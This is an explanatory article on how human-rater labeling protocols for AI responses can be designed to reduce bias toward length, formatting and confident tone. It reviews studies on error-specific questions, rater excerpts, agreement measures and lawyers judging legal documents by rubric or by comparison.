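# Labeling protocols that make raters judge the content of AI responses instead of surface features

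## How response labels are collected and why surface features sway them

Developers of AI assistants rely on human raters to judge responses. A rater reads a prompt and one or two responses to it, answers a question about them, and records the answer as a label. Developers collect tens of thousands of these labels and use them to train new models and rank finished ones. However, raters often favor a response for being long, neatly formatted, fluent or confident when the developer wanted to know which one was correct. This bias then carries over into the trained models and the rankings.

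One way to reduce the influence of surface features is to change the labeling protocol. The protocol consists of the question raters answer, how the responses are displayed, the tools and time raters have, their training, how they are chosen, and how their answers are combined. For instance, raters might be asked about factual errors separately, or shown both responses without formatting. Judging whether such a change worked takes care, because "better labels" can mean several things.

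### The task and the label

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical large collection of labels that NVIDIA released. Raters read a conversation with an assistant and two candidate replies from different models. They then compared the replies on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, or marked that neither was valid, and explained their choice in a sentence or two. Three to five people labeled each pair independently. The project encouraged them to search the web but banned language-model tools. More than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions took part, and the released set has 40,476 pairs.

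A preference label records which response a rater judged better, and sometimes how strongly they preferred it or whether the two tied. Small differences in the protocol change what the label means. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), raters chose the answer they would prefer to receive, on a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle. That question invites personal taste, while "which response has fewer factual errors?" does not, and nobody can tell from the label alone which question a rater had in mind.

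Most preference labels end up in a reward model, a model that developers train to score responses the way raters would. The usual link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry formula. If responses A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that a rater prefers A is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}.$$

If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until the formula assigns high probability to the choices raters made. Developers then have an assistant write many responses, score each with the reward model, and adjust the assistant toward responses that score well. The same formula can also be used to rank assistants, by giving each one a single score and fitting the scores to many votes.

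The formula does not include the rater's reason for choosing A. If raters pick longer responses because they are longer, the best-fitting reward model will reward length. Wang and colleagues' results show how much this depends on the training data. They trained two reward models from the same starting model, one on English-language labels and one on labels for other languages. They tested both on RM-Bench, a set of response pairs in which the wrong response is a correct one with small errors inserted. When both responses were concise, the two models picked the correct one about equally often (84.6% and 84.7%). When the wrong response was the longer one, the English model's accuracy fell to 59.8% and the multilingual model's only to 78.3%.

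### One pair, seen quickly and slowly

In an invented example, the prompt is "Why does pasta take longer to cook in the mountains?" Response A explains in two sentences that air pressure falls with height, so water boils at a lower temperature, and cooler water cooks pasta more slowly. Response B gives the same explanation in 200 words under a bold heading, with a tip about pressure cookers and three bullet points on particular cities. The last bullet gives the boiling point of water in La Paz as 78 °C, without hedging, but the true figure is about 88 °C.

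A rater can see at a glance that B is longer and better organized, and that it sounds knowledgeable. To find the error, the rater has to read to the last bullet, notice that the number could be wrong, look up the boiling point at that altitude, and compare. Response A doesn't help, because it names no city and so contradicts nothing in B. The rater also can't know in advance which claim is wrong, so a thorough check has to cover the other two cities and the pressure cooker too. The rater must then decide whether one wrong number outweighs the extra detail. If the only question in the protocol is "which is better?", that decision is left to each rater.

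Raters can take shortcuts when they judge responses. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked crowd workers to mark ten types of error in model outputs. The workers agreed most about refusals, which are easy to spot, and least about factual errors, which take far more effort to check. They also missed more factual errors when the output's tone was assertive.

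Psychologists describe this kind of judgment with the lens model, in which a judge cannot observe quality directly and infers it from visible cues. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, applied the idea to PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated 29,347 responses from 21 models on a scale of 1 to 100. Up to four models answered each prompt, so Chen and colleagues could compare responses to the same prompt while controlling for the model. Length had the strongest association with ratings of any feature they measured. A one-standard-deviation increase in length was associated with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. The survey participants completed beforehand about what mattered to them in a response did not mention length.

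Participants also judged longer responses to be more factual and informative. That association was modest (0.09 in standardized units), but the density of names and numbers, which Chen and colleagues used as a proxy for informativeness, had almost none (0.01). Votes on public sites where visitors compare assistants show related patterns. On the French site analyzed in *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), bold text and varied vocabulary were the most stable correlates of winning. These associations are all observational, so a longer response may have won because it contained more. The clinical comparisons in *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) make that explanation less plausible, at least for medicine, because preferred responses were systematically longer and preference was associated with lower scores on the safety-critical criteria.

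### When length is a cue and when it is quality

A superficial cue is a feature such as length, formatting or confident tone that is easy to see and can sway a label without making the response better. The same feature can be superficial in one response and useful in another. Numbered steps, for example, help someone following a recipe. A thorough explanation with evidence is longer than a vague one, and some users ask for detail, as *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *JudgmentBench* that quality in legal work often lies in edge cases and careful distinctions, which take more words to explain.

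A protocol that left no correlation between length and labels would probably discard good information. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) set a more sensible target for reward models, which is that length alone should not change the score when correctness is held fixed. They tested this on grade-school mathematics, where an answer can get longer without becoming more or less correct. Each problem had an incorrect answer, a concise correct one (171 words on average) and a verbose correct one (477 words). A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often, whichever correct version it is given. An older reward model picked the correct answer much more often when it was verbose. Several newer ones, trained on data curated to remove the preference for length, did worse with the verbose version, and so sometimes preferred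 a short wrong answer to a long right one. Human raters could plausibly make the same mistake under a badly designed correction for length, though the experiment involved no raters.

### Accuracy, sensitivity and agreement

Researchers judge a change of protocol by three outcomes, and they can move separately.

Label accuracy is the share of labels that match the reference labels, which researchers treat as correct. It is the most important outcome and the hardest to measure, because someone has to produce the reference labels.

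Sensitivity to a cue is how much the labels shift when the cue changes and the substance stays the same. Measuring it requires specially made pairs of responses. *Judging the Judges* (2026), a study of LLM judges (language models that stand in for human raters), used two kinds of pairs to test sensitivity to length. In one set of 50 pairs, the longer response was the base response plus filler. In another, the longer response was complete and the shorter one was truncated. A judge that only counts words would prefer the longer response in both sets, while one that judges content would prefer it only in the second. Three of the judges favored the filler (bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference) but still picked the complete response over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of cases. A single test with longer responses would not have separated their preference for filler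 from their ability to recognize a better response.

Agreement is how often raters give the same item the same label. Its simplest form is percent agreement:

$$P_o = \frac{\text{items on which both raters gave the same label}}{\text{all items}}$$

Two raters who guess will also coincide now and then, so many studies report Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

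$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}, \qquad P_e = \sum_k p_{1k}\, p_{2k}$$

Here $p_{1k}$ and $p_{2k}$ are the shares of items to which the first and second raters gave label $k$. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement.

Suppose two raters label 100 pairs, each with a longer and a shorter response. Each rater chooses the longer one in 80 pairs. They both choose the longer one in 70 pairs and the shorter one in 10, so percent agreement is 0.80. Chance agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. If each rater had chosen the longer response in half the pairs and they had still agreed on 80, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.60. Kappa is lower in the first case because it discounts chance agreement, which is more likely when both raters favor longer responses.

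Kappa is undefined when both raters give every item the same label. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark on when an assistant should use what it remembers about a user, two raters checked 400 items for whether a stated preference was still valid, and both said yes every time. Observed agreement and chance agreement were both 100%, so kappa was zero divided by zero. Two raters who always picked the longer response would produce the same result. On another question about the same 400 items, where the raters used more than one category, agreement was 99.25% and kappa was 0.985, so the two measures can also be nearly equal.

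Filtering labels before calculating agreement can raise the published figure. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.890, a measure that penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. Before calculating it, they kept only the three labels closest to one another for each pair and discarded pairs where even those three differed by more than two steps. The result describes agreement in the released data but gives little indication of how often raters agree before filtering.

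Individual raters do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people returned after three days to judge the same pairs with their earlier choices hidden, and they favored the same side in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The sample is small, but the result suggests that some disagreement between raters comes from inconsistency in each rater's own judgments.

Neither formula takes the correct answer into account, so raters who share a mistake can agree very well. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, use measurement theory to explain that agreement is evidence of reliability (a measurement repeats) but doesn't establish validity (it measures the right thing). The labeling teams they interviewed mostly knew this but still aimed for high agreement because outsiders expected to see it.

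### Where the correct answer comes from

Accuracy needs a standard, and studies get one in three ways.

Some tasks have answers that can be checked, such as math problems with known results and programs with tests. These answers give the clearest standard for judging a response, but most of what people ask an assistant has no answer key, and the obvious substitutes are misleading. Yang and colleagues give the example of judging legal briefs by which side won, which is unreliable because the outcome also depends on the facts and the law.

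Even where an answer key exists, it may cover only part of what raters were judging. For programming tasks, Wang and colleagues told raters to consider comments and coding style along with correctness. A reward model trained on those labels alone picked the right solution in 54.8% of the coding pairs in JudgeBench, a benchmark where only correctness counts. That is barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause is the difference between what raters were asked to judge and what the benchmark measures. If so, some labels that look inaccurate are accurate judgments by the broader criteria raters were given.

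Experts can carefully label examples for tasks that have no answer key. Hosking and colleagues labeled 300 examples for each error type themselves and used the results to estimate how many errors the crowd workers had missed. They conceded that their own labels were not strictly unbiased. Experts can share a blind spot or be swayed, if less readily, by the same surface features as other raters. They are also expensive, so they usually label only a small subset, and Harvey and colleagues' interviewees warned that an unrepresentative subset will systematically miss problems. A cheaper reference is the majority label, the one most raters gave an item, but it works only if the majority was right, which is a problem when most raters may share the same bias.

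The remaining option is to build responses at known quality levels. RM-Bench does this by inserting errors, sometimes as small as one word, and having people verify the result. Yang and colleagues instead prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write excellent, good or intermediate documents for 30 legal tasks. The prompts set the level in six respects, such as precision and analytical depth, and the instructed levels were treated as the true quality ranking. A lawyer with over 30 years of practice found the differences realistic.

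A method for producing documents of different quality can also create a visible cue to which one is better. In Yang and colleagues' comparisons, the higher-level document was also the longer one 99.3% of the time. Always choosing the longer document would therefore have scored 99.3% against this standard, compared with 66.9% for the practicing lawyers.

Yang and colleagues went back to test how much this mattered. They regenerated the weaker documents so that each was longer than its excellent counterpart, and 12 of the original lawyers judged 300 of the altered pairs. The share who preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. To split the effect, Yang and colleagues assumed that length helps the excellent document when it is longer exactly as much as it hurts when it is shorter. With $L$ for the part that goes with length and $Q$ for everything else,

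$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L, \qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L,$$

which gives $L$ = 13.3 percentage points and $Q$ = 7.0. About two-thirds of the lawyers' original advantage over chance therefore went with length. The uncertainty is wide: the 95% interval for the share left over runs from 5.8% to 56.5%. The rewritten documents may also have gained some real analysis along with the extra words, so even this experiment cannot fully separate a bias toward length from a fair preference for thoroughness.

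## Separate questions for each type of error

A developer can replace a single overall score with a separate question for each fault, such as whether the response is off topic, contains a factual error, or refuses a reasonable request. Hosking and colleagues compared the two approaches in 2023, using models that are now long outdated.

The study used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions. Four language models wrote some of them, and the rest were the human-written originals from the same datasets. One group of crowd workers answered ten yes-or-no questions about each text: whether it was harmful, ungrammatical, repetitive, badly formatted, off topic, factually wrong, unfaithful to the request or self-contradictory, whether it refused a reasonable request, and whether it went beyond what a chatbot can do, for example by offering to make a phone call. Other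 workers scored the same texts from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important. There were 4,440 annotations in total, including quality checks. The instructions for the ten questions told raters to look facts up on Google or Wikipedia, while those for the overall score asked only how happy the rater would be to receive the response.

### What the overall score left out

To find out which errors moved the overall scores, Hosking and colleagues predicted each text's score from its errors:

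$$\hat{s} = b - \sum_{j=1}^{10} w_j e_j$$

Here $e_j$ is 1 if raters marked error $j$ and 0 otherwise, $b$ is the predicted score of a text with no errors, and $w_j$ is the number of points that error $j$ takes off the prediction. The weights come from a lasso regression, which penalizes each weight in proportion to its size, so weights that barely improve the prediction shrink to exactly zero.

Six of the ten error types kept a weight above zero. Refusals counted against a response the most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the request counted much less. The four error types with zero weight were the rarest, each appearing in under 1% of texts, so harmfulness probably got zero weight only because these models wrote almost nothing harmful.

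Hosking and colleagues attribute the low weight on factuality to raters taking shortcuts. Raters who gave only a score may have noticed factual errors and forgiven them, but it seems more likely that they never noticed, since nobody had told them to check. The regression may also have underestimated the weight, because it relied on errors marked by crowd workers, who turned out to miss most factual errors. If many texts marked as clean also contain errors, the difference between clean and faulty texts looks smaller than it is, which pushes the weight toward zero. So the regression can't show how much raters care about factual errors once they know about them.

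Answering the ten questions also changed raters' overall scores. These raters gave an overall score at the end, and in almost every case their scores correlated more strongly with the marked errors than did those of raters who had never seen the questions. Some of that is inevitable when the same person supplies both numbers, but the order of the models also changed. Raters who gave only a score put Falcon 40B first (3.79) and MPT 30B just behind (3.76). Raters who had first checked for errors put MPT first (3.77) and Falcon well behind (3.66). They had marked 8.1% of Falcon's outputs as misrepresenting the request, against 3.1% of MPT's.

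Separate questions also show where raters disagree. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For a yes/no question,

$$P_e = 2\pi(1-\pi),$$

where $\pi$ is the average share of "yes" answers. The choice matters when errors are rare. Suppose two raters check 100 responses, each marks an error in five, and they pick the same response only twice. They agree on 94 of the 100. Kappa is 0.37 and AC1 is 0.93, because AC1 gives much more credit for all the responses that both raters passed. Even by this generous measure, agreement was 0.64 for factuality, against 0.94 for refusal.

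### A response under the wrong prompt

Hosking and colleagues included some pairs in which one response came from the same model but answered a different prompt. Raters correctly marked these responses down for relevance and for misrepresenting the request. They also scored them below the other response more than 97% of the time, so they were paying attention. But they marked more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses too, even though the wrong prompt doesn't change whether a response's facts are true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Their answers about repetition, refusal and formatting did not change.

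Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters form an opinion of a response on first reading and then find errors that fit it. This is the halo effect, in which an overall impression of a response affects ratings of its separate attributes. Alternatively, raters may have taken "factually incorrect" in its everyday sense. Someone who asks about pasta and gets a gin recipe might well call the answer incorrect, whatever the instructions say. Either way, the factuality ratings reflected more than factual accuracy.

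Language models that label text can show a similar effect. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), a language model rated business models 12 to 13 percentage points higher when the prompt said that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk, rather than an unknown person, backed the business.

### The same question, asked about a confident response

In their second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed the models to sound hesitant, authoritative, simple or complex, or gave no such instruction, and collected 1,500 outputs. Raters never saw the instructions. A separate group confirmed that the tone had changed as intended. Because tone might also change how many errors a model makes, the researchers compared the crowd's answers with their own labels, 300 for each error type.

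They left out refusals, which the hesitant instruction had raised from 3.5% of responses to 24%. These are the shares of the remaining responses in which each side found a factual error:

| Hidden instruction | Crowd workers | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% |

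Crowd workers missed most factual errors in every tone except the hesitant one. The shortfall was about 16 percentage points for responses written with no tone instruction, 5 for hesitant responses and 22 for authoritative ones. Crowd workers also rated the authoritative responses most accurate and the hesitant ones least accurate, while the authors found the reverse. The hesitant responses tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes. A developer who asked crowd workers specifically about factual errors would therefore still have chosen the least accurate tone.

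The percentages in the authors' column are imprecise. If they spread their 300 examples evenly over the five conditions, each percentage is based on at most about 60 responses. The difference between no instruction and the authoritative instruction is then only two or three errors, and the difference between the hesitant and authoritative instructions is perhaps eight. The same pattern appeared for misrepresenting the request, where the crowd's shortfall grew from 6 points for hesitant responses to nearly 17 for authoritative ones.

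The effort of checking facts can't be the only reason crowd workers missed factual errors, because they also missed repetition in authoritative responses, which raters can notice without looking anything up. Crowd workers marked repetition in 1.2% of these responses, while the authors marked it in 10.5%.

The pay gives a rough idea of how much checking workers did. Hosking and colleagues paid £0.30 for a pair of responses with overall scores and £0.60 for a pair with error questions, and the median worker earned over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker would spend less than three minutes on a pair with error questions, including the time to read both responses, answer at least seven questions about each, and look up any doubtful facts.

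The way Hosking and colleagues combined answers may also have hidden some errors. In the first experiment, four raters judged each output, and the most common answer became its error label. If only one rater looks up a number and finds it wrong, the other three outvote that rater. Majority voting makes sense when mistakes are random, but it works badly when an error is hard to find, because the one rater who reports it is more likely to be right than the three who disagree.

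### Weighing errors and finding them

Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, split the judgment into three broad questions. They had GPT-4 answer 40 general-knowledge questions in 12 ways, varying the number of factual errors, whether the spelling or grammar was bad, and the length (about 50 or 100 words). They edited the answers by hand where GPT-4 had not followed instructions. Crowd workers compared the answers in pairs, first choosing the better one overall and then judging accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. The idea of separate ratings came from translation, where evaluators have long marked errors by type. Rubrics, which list specific criteria that a rater scores one by one, split the judgment more finely. Yang and colleagues had experts write them for legal documents.

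Wu and Aji turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, the system that chess uses. It is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. Everyone starts at 1,000, and a lead of 73 points means about a 60% chance of winning. The most telling comparison is between a short correct answer and a longer one with about three minor factual errors:

| | Correct, 50 words | Three minor errors, 100 words |
|---|---|---|
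| Crowd, one question | 970 | 1032 |
| Crowd, accuracy only | 963 | 1036 |
| Experts, one question | 1029 | 1024 |
| Experts, accuracy only | 1040 | 1044 |
| GPT-4, one question | 1096 | 1206 |
| GPT-4, accuracy only | 1158 | 993 |

Crowd workers preferred the longer, wrong answer on the single question, and preferred it by slightly more when asked only about accuracy. They barely distinguished a short correct answer (963) from a short one with major errors (955), even though some of the major errors were as serious as recommending ten cups of coffee a day for stress. The experts, 20 people with master's degrees who judged only a sample, rated the two answers in the table about equally on both questions. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the wrong answer on the single question but rated the correct one much higher on the accuracy question.

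The difference is most likely because GPT-4 had been finding errors without giving them much weight. Wu and Aji saw in its explanations that it sometimes preferred a long answer with major errors to a short correct one even after detecting the errors. A question about accuracy alone stops length and detail from outweighing them. Crowd workers had mostly missed the errors, so they had nothing to weigh differently. In the earlier pasta example, a separate factuality question helps a rater who knows that 78 °C is wrong for La Paz but is unsure how much that should count, but it doesn't help a rater who doesn't notice the error.

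### Keeping one answer from leaking into the next

If the halo effect comes from answering several questions about a response in one sitting, raters could answer them in separate sittings. Researchers usually look for the effect in correlations between ratings of different attributes, but ratings can also correlate because the attributes themselves are related. For machine-written stories, *Of Human Criteria and Automatic Metrics* (2022) reports an average correlation of about 0.41 between ratings on different criteria, from 0.16 for relevance and surprise to 0.62 for coherence and engagement. A coherent story is plausibly more engaging, and systems that were better on one criterion tended to be better on all of them. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025), people compared human and AI tutors on four metrics. Ratings on several of the metrics were correlated,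 and the study could not establish whether the metrics' definitions overlapped or raters failed to distinguish them.

A better experiment changes how raters answer and keeps the texts the same. *RankME* (Novikova, Dušek and Rieser, 2018) did this with short texts that three systems had generated from structured data. Crowd workers rated each text's informativeness (whether it included everything in the data), naturalness (whether a native speaker could have written it) and overall quality. In one version, they answered all three questions in one task. In the other, each question was a separate task, and workers who judged naturalness did not see the underlying data.

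On a conventional six-point scale, the correlation between naturalness and quality fell from 0.54 to −0.01 when workers rated them in separate tasks. Two other rating methods gave similar drops. In one of them, RankME, which the paper introduces, workers score several texts at once relative to a reference text whose score is fixed, and the correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.04. Agreement between raters mostly improved too. For quality, the intraclass correlation (an agreement measure for numerical ratings by several people) rose from 0.02 to 0.41 on the six-point scale and from 0.10 to 0.68 with RankME. But agreement on informativeness fell from 0.93 to 0.78 on the six-point scale.

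Some of the separation may come from the study's design. Workers who couldn't see the data couldn't let missing information affect their naturalness ratings, whether or not they answered the other questions separately. The correlation between informativeness and quality rose from 0.00 to 0.54 on the six-point scale, which Novikova and colleagues attribute to workers seeing the data for both questions. A correlation of about zero between naturalness and quality is also a strange goal, since the instructions defined quality as including fluency. Novikova and colleagues had no reference labels, so they couldn't determine which version was more accurate.

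The useful lesson for AI responses is probably to show raters only the information they need for each question. A rater who judges grammar doesn't need the prompt, and a rater who checks a claim doesn't need the confident paragraph around it. *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019) used the same separation to rank 20 competing systems and a baseline, again hiding the data from people who rated naturalness. The drawback is that someone has to read each text once per task, so ten error types would require ten readings instead of one. A developer could keep separate passes for only the one or two attributes that matter most.

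Separate passes don't fix a vague question. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), raters compared human-written scientific texts with a language model's attempts to improve them, rating each pair on several dimensions. All five raters interviewed afterwards described the task as difficult, and they mostly found the questions too subjective, except the one about clarity. Clarity was also one of the two dimensions on which raters most strongly favored the rewritten texts (by 0.44 on a scale from −2 to +2). Raters may find it easiest to answer questions about qualities they can see on the page. Definitions may matter too. Chen and colleagues consider it an open question whether defining the same attributes differently changes the link between the attributes people say they value and the ratings they give.

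### Making raters show what they relied on

Asking raters for the passage that supports their label is a more direct way to make them read. In *Why Is That Relevant?* (2016), McDonnell, Lease and colleagues tested this with crowd workers who judged whether web pages were relevant to search queries. Some workers only gave a label, while others also had to copy two or three supporting sentences from the page. Each version collected five labels on each of 700 pages. The reference labels came from TREC, a long-running program for evaluating search engines.

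The excerpt improved the labels even though McDonnell and colleagues initially ignored what the excerpts contained. Single labels matched the reference on relevant versus not relevant 65% of the time without an excerpt and 80% with one. (Always answering "relevant" would have scored 54%.) With five labels combined, the excerpt raised accuracy from 86% to 92%. It also raised agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters), from 0.61 to 0.79. Separate questions had not improved both accuracy and agreement for crowd workers in Wu and Aji's experiment.

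The excerpts helped more when they were used to check the labels. When McDonnell and colleagues kept only labels whose excerpts overlapped with another rater's, combined accuracy rose to 96%. In a third version, a second worker saw the first one's label and excerpt and could confirm or change the label. These reviewers corrected 82% of the first worker's mistakes and introduced none. One worker plus one reviewer reached 85% accuracy.

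Copying an excerpt added little time for workers who stayed. Those who completed 20 or more tasks averaged 29 seconds with the excerpt and 27 without, and McDonnell and colleagues paid $0.05 for either version. Only 8% of workers completed that many tasks, though they did about half of the labeling. Newcomers took longer to reach their usual speed when they had to copy an excerpt. Workers who disliked copying may also have left early, and if so, some of the gain comes from which workers remained. *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* (Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues, 2020) describes an older study of movie reviews in which marking the supporting words doubled labeling time, though raters could mark several passages per review.

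Kutlu and colleagues give two reasons why requiring an excerpt might work. Finding a convincing excerpt for a random label takes about as much effort as doing the task properly, so raters gain less by guessing. Software can also easily confirm that the excerpt appears in the text. Reasons in the rater's own words are harder to check. McDonnell and colleagues point to earlier work in which compulsory free-text comments produced a lot of unhelpful text that was hard to filter out automatically.

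It is less clear how well this carries over to factual errors in AI responses. Raters can quote the part of a web page that makes it relevant, but they have to look outside a response for evidence that it gives the wrong boiling point for water in La Paz, and a rater who believes the response has no errors has nothing to quote. Requiring an excerpt only for "yes" answers would even reward missing the error, because answering "no" would be less work. It would be better to ask every rater, whichever way they answer, to copy the claim they think is most likely to be wrong and record what they found when they checked it.

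## Lawyers scoring with checklists and by direct comparison

Yes-or-no questions about errors didn't help crowd workers much, because they had mostly missed the errors. Practicing lawyers are more likely to notice errors in a legal document. For JudgmentBench, Yang and colleagues had lawyers score such documents against a detailed rubric and also choose the better of two. Choosing took less than half the time and matched the intended quality order far better, but much of that better match may come from the documents' length.

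### Scoring one document or choosing between two

The 30 tasks come from BigLaw Bench, a private benchmark that the legal AI company Harvey compiled. Sixteen concern transactions, such as drafting a closing checklist for a stock purchase, and 14 concern litigation, such as analyzing a deposition transcript. Each task has a prompt, usually some source documents, and a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria that legal experts wrote and other experts reviewed. Some criteria award points for things the response should contain, and others deduct points for faults such as invented facts or irrelevant material. For example, a rubric for finding the clauses that a change of ownership would trigger might award points for naming the termination clause and deduct one point for each clause that isn't in the contract.

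Yang and colleagues recruited 51 lawyers with a median of ten years' experience. Eleven volunteered through the pro bono programs of two large law firms, and the data-labeling company Snorkel AI supplied the other 40. Each lawyer received the tasks in random order and alternated between the two protocols. For every task, the software drew one excellent, one good and one intermediate document from 50 versions of each.

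Under the rubric protocol, the lawyer scored the three documents one at a time, criterion by criterion. Under the comparison protocol, the lawyer saw the three possible pairs, chose the better document in each, and could not declare a tie. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences, and could skip tasks outside their expertise. The two sets of labels cover the same tasks and the same pool of lawyers, but no lawyer judged the same task both ways, so the labels can't be used to compare one lawyer's rubric scores with that lawyer's preferences on a given task.

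### Measuring recovery of the intended order

Yang and colleagues then checked how well each protocol recovered the intended order of intermediate, good and excellent. For the rubrics, they averaged the scores that all lawyers gave to each level on a task. For the comparisons, they fitted the Bradley-Terry formula to all the votes on a task, which also gives each level a score. They ranked the three levels by these scores and calculated Spearman's rank correlation with the intended order. For three items without ties, this is

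$$\rho = 1 - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{3} d_i^2,$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between a level's rank and its intended rank. A perfect order gives 1, swapping two neighboring levels gives 0.5, and a full reversal gives −1. Random orders average 0. The reported correlation is the mean over the 30 tasks.

They also calculated a win rate, the share of individual judgments that favored the higher level. They treated a lawyer's three rubric scores on a task as three implied comparisons, counting each tie as half a win.

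| | Comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Mean rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of individual judgments | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Tasks with good above intermediate | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Tasks with excellent above good | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.74 minutes |

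The average rubric scores put two quality levels in the right order little more often than chance would. Even for excellent and intermediate documents, the order was right in only 17 tasks.

The gap looks much larger in the rank correlations than in the win rates because the correlations pool many votes. Each pair of levels on a task received 17 votes on average. If each voter independently has a 66.9% chance of favoring the higher level, a majority of 17 will favor it about 93% of the time. With a 54.2% chance, the majority will favor it only about 64% of the time. More votes don't help if a rubric gives excellent documents no more points on average than weaker ones. The win rates matter more to a developer who collects only a few labels per pair, and even the better protocol disagreed with the intended order a third of the time.

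### Time and cost

Both protocols needed three judgments to cover a task's three documents, so the times are comparable. The lawyers spent about 242 hours in total, not counting 56 judgments with recorded times over 30 minutes. Yang and colleagues value this at $242,000, using a billing rate of $1,000 an hour. The same time would cost about $48,500 at $200 an hour, or $24,000 to $36,000 at the $100 to $150 an hour that Snorkel AI typically paid its lawyers.

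These totals don't include the time spent writing the rubrics. Nagl (2026) reports in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, that each item of *PLawBench* (2026), a Chinese legal benchmark, took about three expert hours to build, including its rubric. A rater working at the median rubric speed could score 38 documents in that time, so writing a rubric is worthwhile only when raters reuse it many times.

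The lawyers also seem to have worked too quickly to read everything. In half the pairs, the two documents differed by about 600 words or more, and excellent documents were typically twice as long as intermediate ones, so the three documents for a task would usually total at least 2,600 words. Three comparisons at the median speed take under six minutes. Most people could not read the three documents in that time, let alone the source documents, some of which ran to more than 100 pages. The instructions allowed lawyers to skim or search the source documents. Someone who skims will probably rely more on what is visible at a glance, including length.

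### Reversing the length

The length-reversal test changed only the weaker document in each pair. If the excellent document had 1,200 words and the weaker one 800, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a new version of the weaker one with a target of 1,600 words, reversing the 400-word gap. The prompt still asked for the lower quality level.

The lawyers' preference for the excellent document fell more sharply against intermediate documents (from 74.4% to 42.8% over 180 pairs) than against good ones (from 64.2% to 45.0% over 120 pairs). Based on both drops, an estimated share of about 66% of the original advantage above chance was associated with length.

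After the reversal, the lawyers chose the document that was supposed to be worse 56% of the time. They may be biased toward longer documents, or the lengthened documents may have been better. The original prompt told the model to be concise and avoid padding, so when it had to double its word count, it may have covered more issues, cited more provisions and explained more steps. If the extra words added substance, the lawyers were right to change their minds, and the "intermediate" label was no longer accurate.

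In the original data, the preference for the higher-level document did not grow steadily with the gap in word count, which complicates both explanations. The preference was 64.0% in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest, and it peaked at 70.7% in between. If lawyers valued each additional word, whether out of bias or for its content, larger gaps should have produced stronger preferences. Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may respond more to which document is longer than to how much longer it is.

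Less experienced lawyers agreed with the intended order more often. Those with three years of experience or less preferred the higher-level document 74.6% of the time, compared with 55.7% for those with 20 years or more, though the groups contained only three and seven lawyers respectively. This could mean that the most experienced lawyers were the worst judges of quality, but it seems at least as likely that some of them prefer a shorter memo. Yang and colleagues describe the advantage of comparison over rubrics as more consistent among highly experienced lawyers, but in win rates it was smallest for those with 20 years or more, at 5 points.

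The reversal test also makes the advantage of direct comparison over rubrics less certain. It implies that lawyers would prefer the excellent document 57.0% of the time if both documents were equally long, less than three points above the rubric win rate of 54.2%. The two figures come from different samples, and rubric scores may also depend on length, since a longer document has more chances to include items on the rubric. Scoring the lengthened documents with the rubrics would have allowed a fair comparison, but nobody did so.

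### Whether the rubrics or the intended order failed

The low rubric correlation could mean that rubrics are a poor way to judge legal work, that these particular rubrics were poor, or that the intended order was wrong. The detailed scores give some evidence about each.

When Yang and colleagues compared lawyers' scores on each positive criterion between documents of different quality levels, about three-quarters of the comparisons were ties. Excellent documents scored higher than intermediate ones on 14.1% of criterion comparisons and lower on 10.5%. Lawyers' total scores varied widely, so the ties did not occur because every document got nearly full marks. In the five rubrics that Yang and colleagues examined in detail, 80% of the criteria matched one of the six qualities that the prompts had varied, but most of those criteria concerned completeness. If a criterion gives points for mentioning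 a provision, a memo that analyzes the provision better earns no more points on it.

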